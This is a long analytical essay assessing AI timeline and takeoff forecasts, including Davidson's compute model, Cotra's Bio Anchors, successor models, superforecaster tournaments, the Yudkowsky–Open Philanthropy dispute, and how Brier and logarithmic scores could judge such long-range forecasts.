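One critic who read the model's code found that raising the compute requirement for the hardest tasks lowers it for easy tasks. There is no good reason for this link. Suppose a forecaster raises the requirement for the hardest tasks from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ effective FLOP but still thinks that 20% of tasks need 10³². The gap between the two widens from 4 to 7 orders of magnitude. The code also uses this gap to space out the thresholds below 20%, so the threshold for 5% of tasks drops from about 4 × 10³⁰ to 3 × 10²⁹, and wake-up comes two and a half years earlier.

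This matters more now than it seemed to in 2023, because AI has since reached the affected region. For a model at 6 × 10²⁹, the change moves the share of tasks automated from zero to about 6%, enough to trigger wake-up. Anyone who uses current AI to calibrate Davidson's model is relying on the part of the curve that he justified least. He thought the true distance from 1% to 20% was at least roughly as large as the distance from 20% to 100%, but his code makes it about half as large.

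The same critic also objected to how Davidson drew general lessons from the model. Davidson's forum post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* offered takeaways that he thought would hold even for readers who rejected the framework. One was that, for a given training requirement, a slower takeoff means earlier AGI, because useful AI arrives sooner and has longer to help with research. This is true in the model if only the gap changes. In the real world, whatever slows takeoff might also make AI a poor substitute for human researchers, which could delay AGI. No evidence since 2023 settles this, because no takeoff has happened.

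Trent Kannegieter, in *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023), accepted the feedback loop but gave five reasons to expect it to run more slowly, two of them about the technology. The first was that AI-generated text would pollute the web and degrade training data. Developers have since filtered their data and generated synthetic text to teach particular skills, and better data has been one of the main sources of progress. The second was that models of the 2020 type couldn't reason abstractly and would remain "impact multipliers" for people rather than replacements. The claim about reasoning now looks wrong, given what models have since done in mathematics, but the prediction about jobs was more accurate, since OpenAI's researchers still set the priorities and step in on most of the longer tasks.

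The argument about GDP is harder to judge. Kannegieter expected automation to add less to growth than Davidson assumed, leaving less money for research. AI has so far done little to speed up the world economy, but investors funded the research anyway. Kannegieter also warned that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the company TSMC makes the most advanced chips, would delay progress by about 20 months. Experts surveyed in April 2023 gave, on average, an almost 24% chance of an attack within a year. None came that year, but dependence on Taiwan is still a risk that the model leaves out.

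The fifth argument has held up best. Research teams duplicate one another's work, so doubling their number doesn't double progress. Davidson represented this by raising research effort to the power of 0.7, so ten times the effort gives 10^0.7, or about five, times the progress. Kannegieter thought AI research would be much less efficient, because rival companies keep secrets and excited investors fund bad projects. With a power of 0.1, ten times the effort gives only 1.26 times the progress, and the model's date for full automation moves from 2040 to 2045. A reader replied that an assistant who makes each researcher twice as fast adds no duplication, and this is roughly how AI helps researchers today.

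This reply is weaker once millions of AI researchers are working at the same time. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) explains that research differs from manufacturing because a company that doubles all its inputs can always make the same product twice, but discovering the same idea twice is nearly worthless. Davidson's model, unlike many others, included a penalty for parallel research, which he ranked third among the inputs that affect takeoff speed. His forecast of superintelligence within a year of AGI depends heavily on this penalty. If ten times the labour produces only 1.26 times the progress, that labour is no longer enough for software to double within a month.

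### The successors

Epoch AI's later model, GATE, kept most of Davidson's structure. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes both models as setting the requirement for AGI by comparison with the brain, dividing research into tasks and letting automation speed up progress. GATE's main addition is in how it models investment, which Davidson simply assumed would surge once people woke up to AI's potential. In a review of GATE, Greenblatt thought it was better than Davidson's model at capturing how automation produces revenue and how companies invest that revenue in more chip factories.

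The AI Futures Model, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues released in December 2025, made larger changes. It kept effective compute, diminishing returns to research and the feedback from automation, but dropped the brain comparison and the automation of chip research. It set the requirement for fully automating coding by extending the trend in METR's time horizons. It tracked research taste separately, on the theory that once AI does all the coding, further progress depends mostly on choosing better experiments.

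Basing the forecast on a benchmark instead of the brain gave it a firmer starting point but introduced a new weakness. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures Model for being extremely sensitive to one of its 33 parameters, which sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. Changing that parameter could move the date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons.

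By August 2026 the AI Futures group had largely accepted this point and put most weight on a different measure, how much AI speeds up programmers. In the simplest version, the speed-up minus one grows exponentially. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo estimates that the speed-up was then 2, that the speed-up minus one doubles every five months, and that the speed-up will be 20 when a company would rather dismiss all its programmers than give up AI. Growing from 1 to 19 takes log₂ 19 = 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the company would reach that point in May 2028.

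This method also depends on a quantity that nobody has measured well. Starting from METR's figure of 1.2 instead of 2 delays the date by about a year, to mid-2029. Starting from Anthropic's survey figure of 4 brings it forward to the second half of 2027. These differences are much smaller than the 21-year difference from the time-horizon parameter, because under exponential growth even a large error in the starting level shifts the date by only a few doubling times.

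The August version also corrected an omission that had made takeoff too fast. The earlier version assumed that new algorithms improved AI immediately, but developers have to train a new model to benefit from them. Davidson had mentioned repeated training runs as a possible bottleneck on the way from AGI to superintelligence. Including them in the AI Futures Model made very fast takeoffs less likely.

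## How other forecasters of the same years did

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 people answered questions about threats to humanity. About half were superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record on short-range questions, and the rest were experts on subjects related to existential risk. A few questions were about quantities similar to Cotra's inputs, and 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each of them.

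### The superforecasters' inputs beside Cotra's

| Input | Cotra | XPT superforecasters | Later estimates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million by the end of 2024 | $190 million to $370 million at the end of 2024 |
| Doubling time of that cost afterwards | 2 to 2.5 years | 8.4 years | 7 to 10 months, up to 2025 |
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 | A little under 10¹⁸ in 2025 for a whole run, more for the chip alone |
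| Halving time of the price of computation | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 1.7 to 2.3 years |
| Halving time of the computation needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years, for ImageNet | About 9 months for ImageNet, 8 for language |

The cost estimates in the last column start from GPT-4's $40 million and apply the two measured growth rates. The superforecasters' spending forecast was too low by a factor of 5 to 11, while Cotra's figure for 2025 was too high by a factor of 1.5 to 3.5. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, the year of the tournament, and it cost more than the superforecasters expected any training run to cost by the end of 2024.

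Their long-range figures were further off. They expected the largest run to cost about $300 million in 2050, which implies 3.1 doublings in 26 years, or one every 8.4 years. Grok 4 probably passed $300 million in 2025. According to Hadshar, many participants started from current costs, which one team put at around $10 million, and applied a modest multiplier. They pointed out that big companies were cutting costs and that language models might run short of data. Cotra, by contrast, had worked backwards from what a company could afford. The superforecasters didn't mention the possibility of larger secret runs, although the question covered unreleased models.

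Whether Cotra or the superforecasters did better on FLOP per dollar depends on how it is measured. The superforecasters' figure was nearly right for what a dollar buys in a real training run, while Cotra's corrected figure was about four times too high. But the tournament question was about the retail price of a chip. Epoch AI's 2023 estimate on that basis was 4.2 × 10¹⁸, already six times what the superforecasters expected for 2024, so Hadshar judged Cotra more accurate. The superforecasters also underestimated how fast prices would fall. Part of the gap comes from the question, which left out improvements specific to machine learning, and part from their doubts about technologies such as optical computing.

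The superforecasters did better only on algorithms, largely because they were asked about progress in image classification, while Cotra was forecasting progress towards TAI, which she assumed would be slower than the measured rate. Hadshar put that adjustment at a factor of 1.7. Applying it to the superforecasters' 1.6 years gives 2.7 years, in the middle of Cotra's range.

Multiplying the superforecasters' figures for spending and FLOP per dollar gives a largest run of about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024. Scaling Grok 4's training compute back to that date at fivefold growth a year gives a figure nine times as large. Cotra's corrected inputs were too high by a factor of seven to eight for 2025, so the two forecasts missed the size of the largest run by similar factors in opposite directions. They disagreed more about growth. The superforecasters' rates imply that physical computation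 would grow by a factor of 1.29 a year, compared with 1.87 for Cotra and a measured factor of about 5 up to 2025.

Hadshar put the superforecasters' inputs into Cotra's model but kept Cotra's distribution for the training requirement, which no tournament question covered. The probability of affordable TAI by 2050 fell from 46% to 20%, and the median date moved from about 2050 to about 2090. Even the fastest inputs in the superforecasters' 90% range gave a median of about 2065. Slower spending growth accounted for more of the delay than any other input. Faster algorithms did little to offset it, partly because Cotra capped how far they could improve. The experts' inputs were generally closer to Cotra's but gave dates similar to the superforecasters'. Only five or six of the experts specialised in AI.

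The superforecasters didn't believe the model's result. With their own inputs, it gives a 35% chance of TAI by 2070, but their median forecast in a survey after the tournament was 3.75%. The survey defined TAI as growth of more than 15% in world output in one year. That is about half the growth in Cotra's definition, but the survey required the growth to happen, whereas Cotra required only an AI that would cause it if used wherever profitable. For AGI by 2070, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or has a comparable economic effect, their median was 13%.

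Their long-range answers were also inconsistent. They gave fast growth a 3% chance by 2100, lower than the chance they gave it by 2070. About 38% of them agreed that AGI would arrive by the end of 2072, but only 26% gave it at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2070. These answers are weak grounds for choosing between 3.75% and Cotra's figure.

### Benchmarks, prediction platforms and surveys

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four tests of AI:

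| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four, the superforecasters by more. But the superforecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture about 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

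Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups failed to beat simply extending the current trend. This somewhat supports Cotra's method, since she also extrapolated trends, although many of the questions concerned things that change slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risks, so the results don't show whose view of 2100 to trust.

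Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, had seen the same pattern earlier in forecasts of benchmark scores that he collected between 2021 and 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that scores on the MATH benchmark were far higher than forecasters had thought likely. The forecasters he hired through the company Hypermind were furthest off. Steinhardt's own predictions and those of Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, were the best calibrated. In the second year, machine learning researchers improved, but superforecasters kept underestimating progress.

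Metaculus users were less successful at forecasting training computation. In forecasts Metaculus published in February 2023, the public's median for the largest training run of 2025 was 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and its selected professional forecasters' median was 2.9 × 10²⁵. Training Grok 4 took about 8 times the first figure and 17 times the second. Cotra's 2020 inputs were much closer, partly by luck, even though she chose them over two years earlier and had less information.

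Metaculus forecasters came closer on cost. *What will the most expensive AI training run be* resolved at $178 million for the first year it covered, against a median forecast of about $128 million. An analysis on Open Philanthropy's website found that Metaculus forecasters had underestimated benchmark performance but overestimated computation. It measured computation by the speed of the world's leading supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, so forecasters could easily overestimate that speed while underestimating the scale of AI training.

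Surveys of AI researchers at first gave later dates than Cotra's. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 2,778 researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a combined 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had given 2060, so one year of events, including the release of ChatGPT, moved the date 13 years earlier. The wording of the question mattered even more. When the question was about fully automating every occupation, the median was 2116, which is 69 years later for nearly the same achievement. A survey median is therefore a poor standard for judging whether Cotra's date of 2050 was early or late.

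Forecasters have since become more accurate over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts were about right on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, and on the mathematics test FrontierMath. They were fairly close on two other tests and 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking. Some forecasters had reasoned that Cybench was hard but had not extended the trend in its scores.

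### The dispute over the late dates

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that Cotra's dates were too late. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, December 2025), he charged that Open Philanthropy and the wider effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, had settled on a median timeline of 30 years or more and a risk of ruin of 10% or less. He believed that these views controlled funding and that the foundation promoted them at the expense of better ones.

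He asked insiders to prove him wrong by showing that, before ChatGPT, people who expected AI sooner or thought it more dangerous had controlled substantial funding, or that the foundation had put its reputation behind their views. He would not count tolerance of internal disagreement or posts by mid-level staff. That excluded Cotra's 2022 update, although it came out three months before ChatGPT.

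Yudkowsky also refused to count the probability that the reports gave to early dates, though it wasn't negligible. In 2020 Cotra gave 15% by 2036, which she raised to 35% in 2022, and Karnofsky gave at least 10%. Yudkowsky compared this to a well-dressed expert on a sinking ship who announces a 10% chance of sinking within the week while somebody else is trying to get the passengers into lifeboats. The comparison works only if the expert slows the evacuation, and several people replied that the foundation had done the opposite.

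Karnofsky oversaw the foundation's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022. In the LessWrong discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he wrote that a 10% to 50% chance by 2036 had seemed high enough to justify urgent action. He had spent considerable time working out what to fund if only ten, five or three years remained. He also doubted that following the people who forecast the earliest dates would have improved the grants, because many of them wanted more money for technical research and less work on policy.

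Written evidence from the time supports part of this. In 2016 Karnofsky wrote that AI would not have ranked so high among the foundation's causes without at least a 10% chance of TAI within 20 years. Another participant in the discussion recalled that staff gave extra attention to early and dangerous scenarios because they thought they could influence those more. A researcher whose centre the foundation had funded agreed that "30 years" and "10%" were fair summaries of the foundation's beliefs, but remembered staff refusing to tell grantees their views, to avoid influencing them.

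Other recollections support Yudkowsky. One person described a private talk in 2018 at which two people close to the foundation took early dates seriously but insisted on confidentiality, because they feared that saying so would draw others to AI without convincing them of the danger. If such secrecy was common, the dates given publicly were later than those some insiders believed. Yudkowsky also noted that a contest for critiques of the foundation's views had given all its prize money to entries arguing for later dates or lower risk. Someone replied that the foundation had inherited the contest from another funder that collapsed, and had not seemed excited by the entries.

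He suspected that the superforecasters, too, had told a funder what it wanted to hear. This is unlikely, because anyone trying to please Open Philanthropy would have moved towards its published forecast of a billion-dollar training run, and the superforecasters in the tournament forecast $35 million. Steinhardt added that the foundation had also paid for his forecasts, and that the AI-focused forecasters he used as a check were surprised too.

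Yudkowsky had included "Oxford EA" in the charge. Toby Ord, a philosopher who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replied on the Effective Altruism Forum with the results of an exercise he ran there in 2017. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* lists the eight participants' median dates for AGI as 2024, 2032, 2034 three times, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle value is 2034, far earlier than Cotra's date. Ord's reply answers the claim about what people at Oxford believed, but not the claim about who controlled the money. His figures also did not help readers who had only the published reports.

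Judging by the discussion, the foundation acted on early dates for transformative AI (TAI), but its best-known public forecast gave a late one. It is not yet clear whether that forecast was wrong. Matthew Barnett's median for TAI, by Cotra's demanding economic definition, is around 2045. Karnofsky now gives a probability of more than 50% by about 2031. He accepted that his earlier dates might count as bad, depending on how foreseeable the change was.

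### What the critics had predicted

Karnofsky's other defence was that very few people had published comparably specific forecasts that now look better. Yudkowsky himself had published few such forecasts. In 2017 he made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030. In December 2022 he tweeted about whether a child conceived then had a fair chance of living to see kindergarten, which would begin around 2028.

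One participant took these two statements by Yudkowsky to imply a median of 2028 to 2030 for AI able to kill everyone and run the economy without people, and guessed that Cotra's 2020 view implied about 2056. On that reading, Yudkowsky was closer if such AI arrives before 2037, and Cotra was closer if it arrives later. The 2037 date comes from comparing the two waits from 2020, 8 and 36 years, as a ratio. The simple midpoint between 2028 and 2056 is 2042. Both of Yudkowsky's statements were partly jokes, and he rejected the comparison. He said his position was that nobody knew the date, and that he had called Cotra's too late only because people pressed him to say in which direction she was wrong.

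Both camps gave probabilities for one event that has since happened, an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky gave it 16% and Cotra's adviser Christiano gave it 8%. Yudkowsky was closer, but he also thought it unlikely, and one event is weak evidence about dates for TAI.

Some forecasters also expected AGI too soon. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, recalled that in 2017 a couple of leading AI safety researchers argued that AGI would arrive within about five years. He thought they were right about the importance of scaling but clearly wrong about the date.

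Karnofsky singled out Daniel Kokotajlo as someone who had been more correct than Karnofsky himself. Kokotajlo had changed the inputs he disagreed with in Cotra's spreadsheet and arrived at a median of about 2030. He called her report the best thing anyone had written on the subject and wanted every discussion of AI timelines to start there. Yudkowsky answered that if the same method could produce 2030 or 2050, people were probably choosing inputs to match their intuitions. Kokotajlo agreed that this often happens, but said that working with the model had changed his intuitions.

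## Scoring forecasts whose dates lie decades ahead

Kokotajlo and Cotra used the same spreadsheet but got medians twenty years apart. Neither date has arrived, so nobody can yet say whose inputs were better. Forecasting researchers have standard ways to score a probability once they know the outcome, and the first few years of these forecasts have already passed.

### How a scoring rule works

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts that reached up to 25 years ahead. Their main measure was the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome x, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

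Brier score = (p − x)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecaster who gives 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The logarithmic score was also used. It is −ln of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad score.

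Both rules are "proper", which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. Not every rule has this property. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 20% chance, and the score is the plain distance between p and x. Saying 20% gives an expected score of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, while saying 0% gives 0.2, so the forecaster does better by lying. With the Brier score, saying 20% gives 0.16 and saying 0% gives 0.2. In general, a forecaster who believes q and says p expects a Brier score of

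(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is smallest when p equals q.

Two hypothetical forecasters give transformative AI (TAI) a 4% and a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2026. If it doesn't arrive by then, the first will have given a probability of 0.96 to what happened and the second 0.80, a ratio of only 1.2 to 1. A reader who had trusted them equally should then place about 55% of their trust in the first. If TAI does arrive by then, the ratio will be 5 to 1 in favor of the second.

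The real figures separate the forecasts even less. In 2022 Cotra gave TAI about a 10% chance by 2026. Her 2020 model gave about 8% by 2030, and so less than that by 2026. If 2026 passes without TAI, the older forecast gains on the newer one by a factor of at most 1/0.9, or 1.11. Strict scoring puts the forecast with the later date slightly ahead, although Cotra and most other forecasters have since moved to earlier dates. The two are consistent because forecasters moved in response to spending, efficiency and capabilities, none of which enters the score, and almost everyone expected 2026 to pass without TAI.

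The year 2036 will be a better test. *Bio Anchors* gave results for three sets of inputs, and *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, a forum critique, lists their probabilities for that year. Their scores would be:

| | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of TAI by 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| Brier score if TAI arrives | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Brier score if it doesn't | 0.0004 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
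| Logarithmic score if TAI arrives | 3.91 | 1.71 | 0.80 |
| Logarithmic score if it doesn't | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

If TAI arrives by then, that will favor the aggressive inputs over the conservative ones by more than 22 to 1. If it doesn't, the conservative inputs will be favored by less than 2 to 1, so even ten more years without TAI would leave considerable room to argue about which inputs were better.

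### How accurate long-range forecasts have been

Nine months before the date on Cotra's draft, Open Philanthropy published *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019), a study of whether forecasts of ten years or more deserve any trust. Muehlhauser found that he could learn very little from past forecasting exercises. Many of the old forecasts were too vague to judge. One from 1964 expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and he asked whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count. Few forecasters had given probabilities, and few studies had compared the forecasts with a simple baseline, such as extending the trend. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with the best-known exercises had ever gone back to check the forecasts.

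Muehlhauser also commissioned a new study of old forecasts. It treated every forecast as a claim about roughly when something would first happen, which led to some odd verdicts. In a footnote on Open Philanthropy's website, he advised against drawing major conclusions from it. Another footnote gives data from the Good Judgment Project, Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournament. About a year before a question closed, ordinary forecasters were on the right side of 50% no more often than chance. Superforecasters did substantially better than chance, and were about as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead. Muehlhauser thought this was at least compatible with accuracy falling slowly over longer periods, though a year is far short of a decade.

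Tetlock and colleagues studied the longest-range forecasts. They asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 which countries would declare that they had nuclear weapons, and asked the second group which borders would change. They chose these subjects because both change slowly, which gave forecasters a reasonable chance of being right.

| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions where the change came within 25 years | 12% | 23% |
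| Specialists' Brier score, all periods | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Other forecasters' Brier score, all periods | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Specialists' Brier score at 25 years | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Score at 25 years for always giving the true base rate | 0.10 | 0.17 |

Specialists on nuclear weapons were clearly better than the other forecasters, even 25 years ahead, but specialists on borders had no advantage. Errors in border forecasts grew 2.5 times as fast as errors in nuclear forecasts. If that trend continued, border forecasts would be no better than a coin toss after a little over 50 years. The samples were small and the forecasters spent about a minute on each country, so the exact scores don't mean much.

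Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the specialists had an advantage on nuclear weapons because the engineering of a bomb is much better understood than the politics that determine borders. Cotra was looking for a similar physical requirement that would make the date of TAI easier to predict, but nobody knows what TAI requires, whereas physicists knew how a bomb could be built.

TAI has also never happened before, which makes it more like another event in the study, the use of a nuclear weapon in combat. In 1997 the specialists gave this an average chance of 11% within 25 years, and the others gave it 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better, 0.01 against 0.06 over the 10- and 25-year forecasts. If somebody had used one in the first ten years, that single event would have reversed the ranking, with the specialists scoring 0.85 and the others 0.73. The specialists' better record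 also doesn't help in looking further ahead, because the two groups gave almost the same chance for the next 100 years, 40% and 42%.

### Scoring the inputs

People who don't want to wait until 2050 can score the forecast's inputs, as most comparisons of *Bio Anchors* with later data do. This is the best way to find out which of Cotra's assumptions were wrong, though it reveals little about whether her date was right.

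FLOP per dollar is easy to measure but has little effect on Cotra's forecast. At the growth rates she expected after 2025, an error of a factor of four moves the date by about a year and a half. The medians of her lowest and highest anchors are 13 orders of magnitude apart, and no measurement has settled which anchor is closest to the truth, so a forecaster who predicted chip prices perfectly could still be wrong about the date of transformative AI by decades.

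Weighting each error by how far it moves the date would help, but the weights would have to come from the model, whose structure is also in doubt. Some inputs will also take decades to check. Hadshar points out that several of Cotra's growth rates cover the whole period from 2025 to 2100, so a final comparison might have to wait until 2100. A rate that looks much too low in 2026 could still be about right as an average over 75 years.

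Some forecasters' dates don't depend on the inputs. The superforecasters thought transformative AI was far less likely than Cotra's model implied when given their own inputs, so their mistakes about the cost of training runs are little evidence about the reasoning behind their view.

### Scoring against current opinion

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander calls the conclusion of *Bio Anchors* twenty years too late. He is comparing it with the dates now under discussion, which he describes as running from the late 2020s to the 2040s. He also counts the recalculated model's date of 2030 in its favour because it "matches the current vibes".

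By the same method, a reader in 2022 who trusted superforecasters would have called Cotra's date decades too early. Opinion has changed since then, but nobody has observed the event. Current opinion also isn't independent of the reports. Kokotajlo started from Cotra's spreadsheet, and his group's later models still use effective compute. If everyone who started from *Bio Anchors* shares one of its mistakes, comparing their views with the report won't reveal it.

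Current opinion does contain real evidence, and there is an honest way to use it. Let q be today's probability that TAI arrives by 2036. The formula for the expected Brier score then shows which old forecast is likely to do better. Cotra gave 15% in 2020 and 35% in 2022:

| Today's probability, q | Expected score of 15% | Expected score of 35% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 25% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
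| 50% | 0.37 | 0.27 |

The later forecast scores better if the reader now puts the probability above 25%, and the earlier one scores better if the reader puts it lower. The result therefore depends on an explicit assumption that readers can reject.

### Scoring the revisions

Good forecasters revise their forecasts, so Cotra's move from a median of 2050 to 2040 in two years doesn't by itself show that her first forecast was bad. But forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their own revisions. Someone who gives TAI a 15% chance of arriving by a given year, and fully expects to raise that to 35% in two years, should say 35% now. Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is.

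A sound forecaster's later probabilities should average out to the initial one, which limits how often large revisions should happen. If the forecaster starts at 15%, the chance of ever reaching 35% is at most 15/35, or 43%, because otherwise the later probabilities would average more than 15%. So Cotra's revision for 2036, from 15% to 35%, is not unusual by itself.

The size of the changes can also be tested. If a sound forecaster starts at probability p, the squares of their changes should add up, on average, to p(1 − p) by the time the outcome is known. For a starting probability of 15%, that is 0.1275. Cotra's move of 20 percentage points contributed 0.04, nearly a third of the expected total, in two of the sixteen years. That is fast but well within what a sound forecaster might do.

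The rule applies to probabilities for a fixed date, not to medians. A forecaster who gives TAI a constant 3% chance each year has a median about 23 years away. After each year without TAI, that median moves a year later, even if the forecaster has learned nothing else. With no news, Cotra's median would have moved later between 2020 and 2022, so her change from 2050 to 2040 was a somewhat larger update than the ten-year difference suggests.

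Her reasons for revising count against the first forecast more than the size of the revision does. She credited most of the change to further thought and conversation, and an ideal forecaster wouldn't need two years to see what follows from evidence already available. In practice all forecasters need time for this, and she had labelled the report a draft. She also admitted having a motive to change her forecast slowly. Forecasters who do that make a string of small revisions in the same direction, which the rule forbids.

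Other forecasters have revised their timelines in both directions. The AI Futures group moved its dates later in 2025, then earlier in 2026, when Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that his median for fully automated coding had gone from late 2029 to mid-2028. They reminded readers that they had promised to update in both directions. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt raised his probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. A sound forecaster would move back and forth, but so would one who overreacts to each new model, and we can distinguish them only over a long series of revisions.

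### What a score leaves open

*Bio Anchors* is a conditional forecast. In Karnofsky's words, it "acts as if" computing power were the only major obstacle. If the computation becomes affordable and TAI doesn't arrive, a defender can still call the forecast right by saying that the data or the training methods were missing.

To prevent this, a forecaster has to put a probability on the condition too. Suppose Cotra had given an 80% chance that scaling is enough, with TAI 46% likely by 2050 if so and 10% likely if not. (Only the 46% comes from her model.) The overall chance by 2050 would be

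0.8 × 0.46 + 0.2 × 0.10 ≈ 39%

If 2050 then came without TAI, the probability that scaling is enough would fall from 80% to 71%. The missed forecast would be evidence against both the date and the assumption that scaling is enough, in proportions she had set beforehand.

Two forecasters can give the same overall probability for different reasons. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 who each give an 18% chance that North Korea will have nuclear weapons in ten years. One thinks the regime will probably fall but would almost certainly build a bomb if it survived. The other thinks it will probably survive but is unlikely to build one. They get the same score whatever happens, though at most one of them is right about North Korea.

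Errors with a common cause also make a record look longer than it is. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave lower probabilities than experts to all four of the AI results that have since come in. Multiplying the four probabilities together, as if the results were independent, favours the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four probably happened mostly because language models improved faster than expected. If they count as a single result, the average probabilities favour the experts by only about 2.5 to 1. Cotra's inputs have the same problem. Enthusiasm for AI increases spending on larger training runs, chip design and research on algorithms, so somebody who underestimates that enthusiasm will be too low on all three.

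The arrival of "transformative AI" may be hard to recognise. Cotra told Filan that the term's lack of concreteness was a drawback. As a proxy, she estimated the cost of training one model that would transform the world *if* many copies were in use everywhere. This is easier to put in a formula but no easier to observe, since companies may never use a model so widely, or may do so only after training a better one.

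Finally, somebody has to choose which forecast to score. The foundation's staff published probabilities of TAI or AGI by 2036 ranging from 8% (Davidson in 2021) to 35% (Cotra in 2022). People now remember the 2020 report and its median of 2050. Admirers can quote the 35% if TAI arrives in 2034, or the 8% if it hasn't arrived by 2036. Muehlhauser complained that both sides in arguments over long-range forecasting similarly list the old predictions that suit them.

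### What a scorable version would have contained

Most of these problems were avoidable in 2020. The reports already gave numerical probabilities, which Muehlhauser had found lacking in nearly every older forecasting exercise. Davidson deliberately ignored most evidence about AI when he estimated an 8% probability of TAI by 2036, and his estimate could have served as a baseline. Cotra's model gave 18%, so it would outscore that baseline by a factor of 2.25 if TAI arrives by 2036 and trail it by a factor of 1.12 if it doesn't.

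To be scored, the target needed either an observable event, such as growth of more than 15% in world output within a year, or a judge. Muehlhauser describes the second option, in which forecasters write down the vague forecast, name somebody to decide later whether it came true, and forecast that person's verdict. The 2022 tournament has a question of this kind, on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists. The question can be scored, although the answer will depend partly on Bostrom. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

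Cotra should have given the inputs to her forecast as ranges with probabilities. She attached no probabilities to her $1 billion and $300 million figures for the largest training run of 2025, so nobody can say whether an actual cost of $500 million means the forecast succeeded. An 80% range for 2025, and another for 2030, would have made the spending forecast possible to score. For algorithmic progress, she would also have had to name the benchmark, because measured rates of progress differ so much.

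The forecasts' largest omission was a set of predicted events between 2020 and transformative AI. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* makes the same complaint about a more recent forecast. It gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but asks for a more precise one with intermediate steps. Using its own definition of AGI, it puts the chance of the prediction coming true at around 6%.

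Intermediate events are most useful when forecasters say in advance how much each event would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. One group put the probability at 20% and the other at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their beliefs the most. Tetlock and colleagues want rival schools to go further and commit beforehand to the size of the change, so that neither can explain away a bad result.

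Cotra could have done this herself. Suppose that in 2020 she had given a 20% chance that AI would finish week-long software projects by the end of 2026, and said that success would raise her probability of TAI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. To keep the average at 15%, she would have had to promise to lower it to 10% if AI still couldn't finish them. Readers could then have checked both the 20% and the promise this year, without waiting for TAI or asking what anyone now thinks of her date.
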